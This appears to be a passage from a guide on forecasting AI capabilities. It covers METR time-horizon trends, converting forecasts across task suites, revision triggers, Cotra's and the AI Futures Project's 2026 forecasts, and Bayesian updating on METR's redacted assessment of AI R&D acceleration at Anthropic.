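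The forecaster should also check whether other reasonable calculations give a similar result for a surprising data point. In its March note, METR found that leaving out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, or 0.7 doublings, but hardly changed the other models' horizons. METR thought the high scores behind this difference looked legitimate, so they are no reason to discard the model, but the estimate's dependence on the public tasks is a reason not to base a new trend on it.

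Waiting for certainty can also make a forecast less accurate. METR's first paper mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Results from later models confirmed the faster pace. A forecaster who had given equal weight to the faster pace and the seven-month trend would have used a doubling time of about five months and been closer to the truth than one who ignored the early evidence.

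The absence of an expected jump is also evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

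### When the task suite changes

If METR changes its tasks, the forecaster should restate her old forecast on the new scale and keep both versions. Joining old values to new ones without saying so can create a trend that neither suite supports. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and METR measured both on both suites:

| Values used | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Implied doubling time |
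| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old suite for both | 137 minutes | 289 minutes | 101 days |
| New suite for both | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 188 days |
| Old for GPT-5, new for Opus 4.5 | 137 minutes | 320 minutes | 89 days |

The mixed series gives a faster pace than either suite.

A forecaster can use models measured on both suites to convert her forecast from the old suite to the new one. She divides each model's new horizon by its old one and multiplies her forecast by the typical ratio. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed different software to run or had been far from the best when they were released. The forecaster should use recent models, since the January change lowered GPT-4's horizon but raised GPT-5's.

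Two weeks before that change, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. Multiplying by the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 (1.11) gives 27 hours on the new suite, and multiplying by GPT-5's (1.56) gives 37. The geometric mean is about 32 hours. The two answers differ by half a doubling, and the restated forecast has to include that extra uncertainty.

A prediction that names a suite still resolves on that suite, under whatever rule the forecaster wrote for missing results. The growth rate should come only from models measured on the same scale. The baseline projection instead compares o1's 40 minutes on one suite with a press figure of 40 hours from the next suite. Both numbers should come from the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November.

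### Revision triggers

A revision trigger is an observation after which the forecaster must recompute the forecast. Writing the trigger down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The thresholds below are judgements for a company like the importer in the earlier examples.

| Observation | Threshold | Source | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successive models above the interval | Two record-setting models in a row above the 80% range, restarting the forecast after the first | METR's page of horizons | Sooner: recompute the starting horizon and growth rate |
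| Rising workplace 80% horizon | Two doublings within nine months on the fixed tasks | Company's tests | Sooner: cut the doubling time at work from 7 months to 5.5 |
| Fewer human interventions | Half as many per job within a year, with no rise in faults found later | Logs of agents' sessions | Sooner: raise the chance of authorisation from 60% to 70% |
| Models below the interval | Best published horizon below the 80% range at two half-yearly reviews, restarting after the first | METR's page of horizons | Later: recompute the starting horizon and growth rate |
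| Flat workplace results | Success on the fixed tasks rises from 80% to less than 88% in a year | Company's tests | Later: double the weight on the 19-month trend, from 25% to 50% |
| Training halt | Two of the three leading developers stop training their best models for over two months | Developers' statements | Later: move capability dates by the length of the halt |
| Dearer completed tasks | Cost per completed task rises 25% in two quarters | Invoices and test results | Later: recalculate the success rate at which delegation pays |
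| Serious incident | An agent costs a similar firm over $1 million, or a regulator restricts the use | Insurer or regulator | Later: cut the chance of authorisation from 60% to 30% |

The workplace thresholds are large enough to distinguish from sampling error. If the success curve is as steep as in the earlier examples, two doublings would raise the success rate on the fixed tasks from 80% to about 93%.

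Each trigger is a reason to revise only the part of the forecast it affects. A serious incident makes managers and insurers more cautious but doesn't make agents less capable, so it would lower the importer's 15% chance of using agents for most declarations to about 8% and leave the 55% chance of capability unchanged. A training halt would lower the chance of capability without making managers and insurers more cautious.

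Companies too small to run their own tests can use public ones. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The first pass by any model would be a good reason for a company to try agents on its own tasks.

Human effort is also worth tracking. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone had the same task, so a change in what people delegate can't explain the difference, as it might in OpenAI's figures. But this was a small trial on one task, and a company should see the result repeated before it assigns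 fewer people to a project.

#### A trigger that was too close to call

Anthropic's experience shows that a numerical trigger can still go wrong. According to Rodriguez, the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private data.

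METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

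Nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2 with data this noisy, so a trigger needs a rule for close calls. An early-warning trigger should fire when the threshold falls inside the measurement's confidence interval, because preparing too soon usually does less harm than preparing too late. A trigger also needs a deadline for the response, since "evaluate the implications" could take a week or a year.

### Scheduled and event-driven reviews

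A company needs scheduled reviews of its forecast because slow progress rarely makes the news. A manager who reacts only to news will see more reasons to move her predicted dates earlier than to move them later. Reviewing the company's own results every quarter and the growth rate every six months is frequent enough, since shorter periods contain little information about the rate.

Triggers are for revisions that can't wait until the next scheduled review. When one fires, the manager recomputes the affected numbers within, say, two weeks and leaves the rest for that review. For each revision she records the date, the old and new probabilities, and the evidence. She should also keep the original forecast and score it separately. Otherwise a correction made the week before the deadline will make her look better at two-year forecasts than she is.

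The record can reveal whether she overreacts. If she expects to raise a probability next month, she should raise it now, so her revisions shouldn't follow a predictable direction. Their size has a benchmark too. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes up to and including the final outcome add up, on average, to:

expected total = p × (1 − p)

For the 65% forecast about eight-hour jobs, the benchmark is 0.23. Suppose the manager moves from 65% to 45%, then to 70%, then to 40%, and agents then pass the test, which takes the forecast to 100%. Her squared changes add up to 0.55. One such total could be bad luck, but if her totals are regularly twice the benchmark, she is overreacting to noise. Totals well below the benchmark suggest that she changes her mind too little.

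### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. On 5 March, she wrote that she expected over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In other projects, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform. These projects were very precisely specified and would have taken people weeks or months. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

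METR's 12-hour estimate alone would not have justified such a large change. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from five hours, a model released when Opus 4.6 was would have had a horizon of 6.4 hours. Twelve hours is 0.9 doublings more, just under one standard deviation given the baseline's shocks and measurement errors. The updating rule, starting from a spread of 0.8, would have raised the growth rate only from 1.7 to 1.8 doublings a year. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 38 hours by the end of 2026. Most of Cotra's revision therefore depended on her other evidence, especially the projects that would take people weeks, which were easier to specify than METR's tasks.

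She doubted the measure as well as her old forecast. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, and thought her colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to keep measuring agents through the end of the year. She also wondered whether "time horizon" still means much beyond a few weeks. Splitting the work of debugging one failing test among several people doesn't help, but a month-long project divides fairly well into pieces, and companies almost always split year-long ones among several people. If all long projects were collections of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

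Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project so that workers can do their parts without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. These doubts matter most for thresholds like 2,000 hours, where a published horizon might rise quickly without giving much evidence of whether agents can run a year-long project.

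The latest value, a press figure from November, is about 40 hours, near the top of her January range but well below her March guess. Reaching that guess would require another 1.3 doublings in the last six weeks of the year. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since both forecasts, but her original median was too low and her revision seems too high.

A January forecast with a wider range would have needed less correction. Under the baseline's assumptions, a one-year forecast centred on 24 hours has a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 10 to 57 hours.

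### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier three times.

Its updates use two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that such a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, if the humans had to work without AI. The table gives median dates from two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

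| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast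 date about six months earlier. Part of the revision came from changes in METR's tasks and part from a judgement about what the milestone requires, neither of which is new progress by AI systems.

By August, the project had become less willing to depend on horizons, since nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* adds a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20:

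doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25

At five months each, this takes 21 months and leads to May 2028. The project's methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027. But his 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a forecast that includes pauses would give later ones.

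The November revision appeared five days after METR's Anthropic assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implies AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is about 80% of the extra pace METR measured. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

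Their individual methods still give different dates. Extending AI's recent gains in research judgement gives mid-to-late 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the project kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it meant matching slower growth. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the broad conclusion.

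### Revising on redacted evidence

Zvi, writing in TheZvi, thinks these revisions went in the right direction but came late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also worries that some people are now revising too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and advises making plans that work whether or not one arrives that year.

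Others changed their minds because of METR's findings. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt, who had expected much less speed-up in 2026, says he was seriously wrong and now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is considerably more likely. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

The main objection is that outsiders can't see the evidence METR relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and would prefer forecasters to revise towards the slower workplace data that OpenAI publishes.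 Mother Jones reports that even Cotra, who works at METR and takes the fast scenario very seriously, told readers that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that critics like Ord are attacking the test scores, which are the only part of the case METR was free to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR's conclusion, but outsiders can't use it to judge how much to trust that conclusion.

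Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a model like the AI Futures Project's in August, which allowed a 4% chance of so large a speed-up, and 10% to a faster model that allowed 40%. If she were certain that the speed-up had happened, the faster model's probability would rise from 10% to 53%. But she has only a report of it. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real. The result then depends on how often METR would report one that wasn't:

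| Chance of a false report | Probability of the faster model |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 53% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 19% |

Readers who trust METR's judgement can therefore justify a large revision to their forecasts. Those who suspect that noisy data or a one-sided selection of evidence misled METR can justify a small one, but they should still revise. The redactions prevent outsiders from estimating the chance of a false report.

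A forecaster can decide in advance how she will respond to new evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a 5 November statement in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised the company's analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". If Anthropic publishes enough data for outsiders to reproduce a roughly twofold speed-up, she might move ten percentage points of probability from the unchanged-pace scenario to the acceleration scenario. The chance of a 2,000-hour horizon in November 2028 would then rise from 63% to 66%, and the chance of a 10,000-hour horizon from 28% to 35%.
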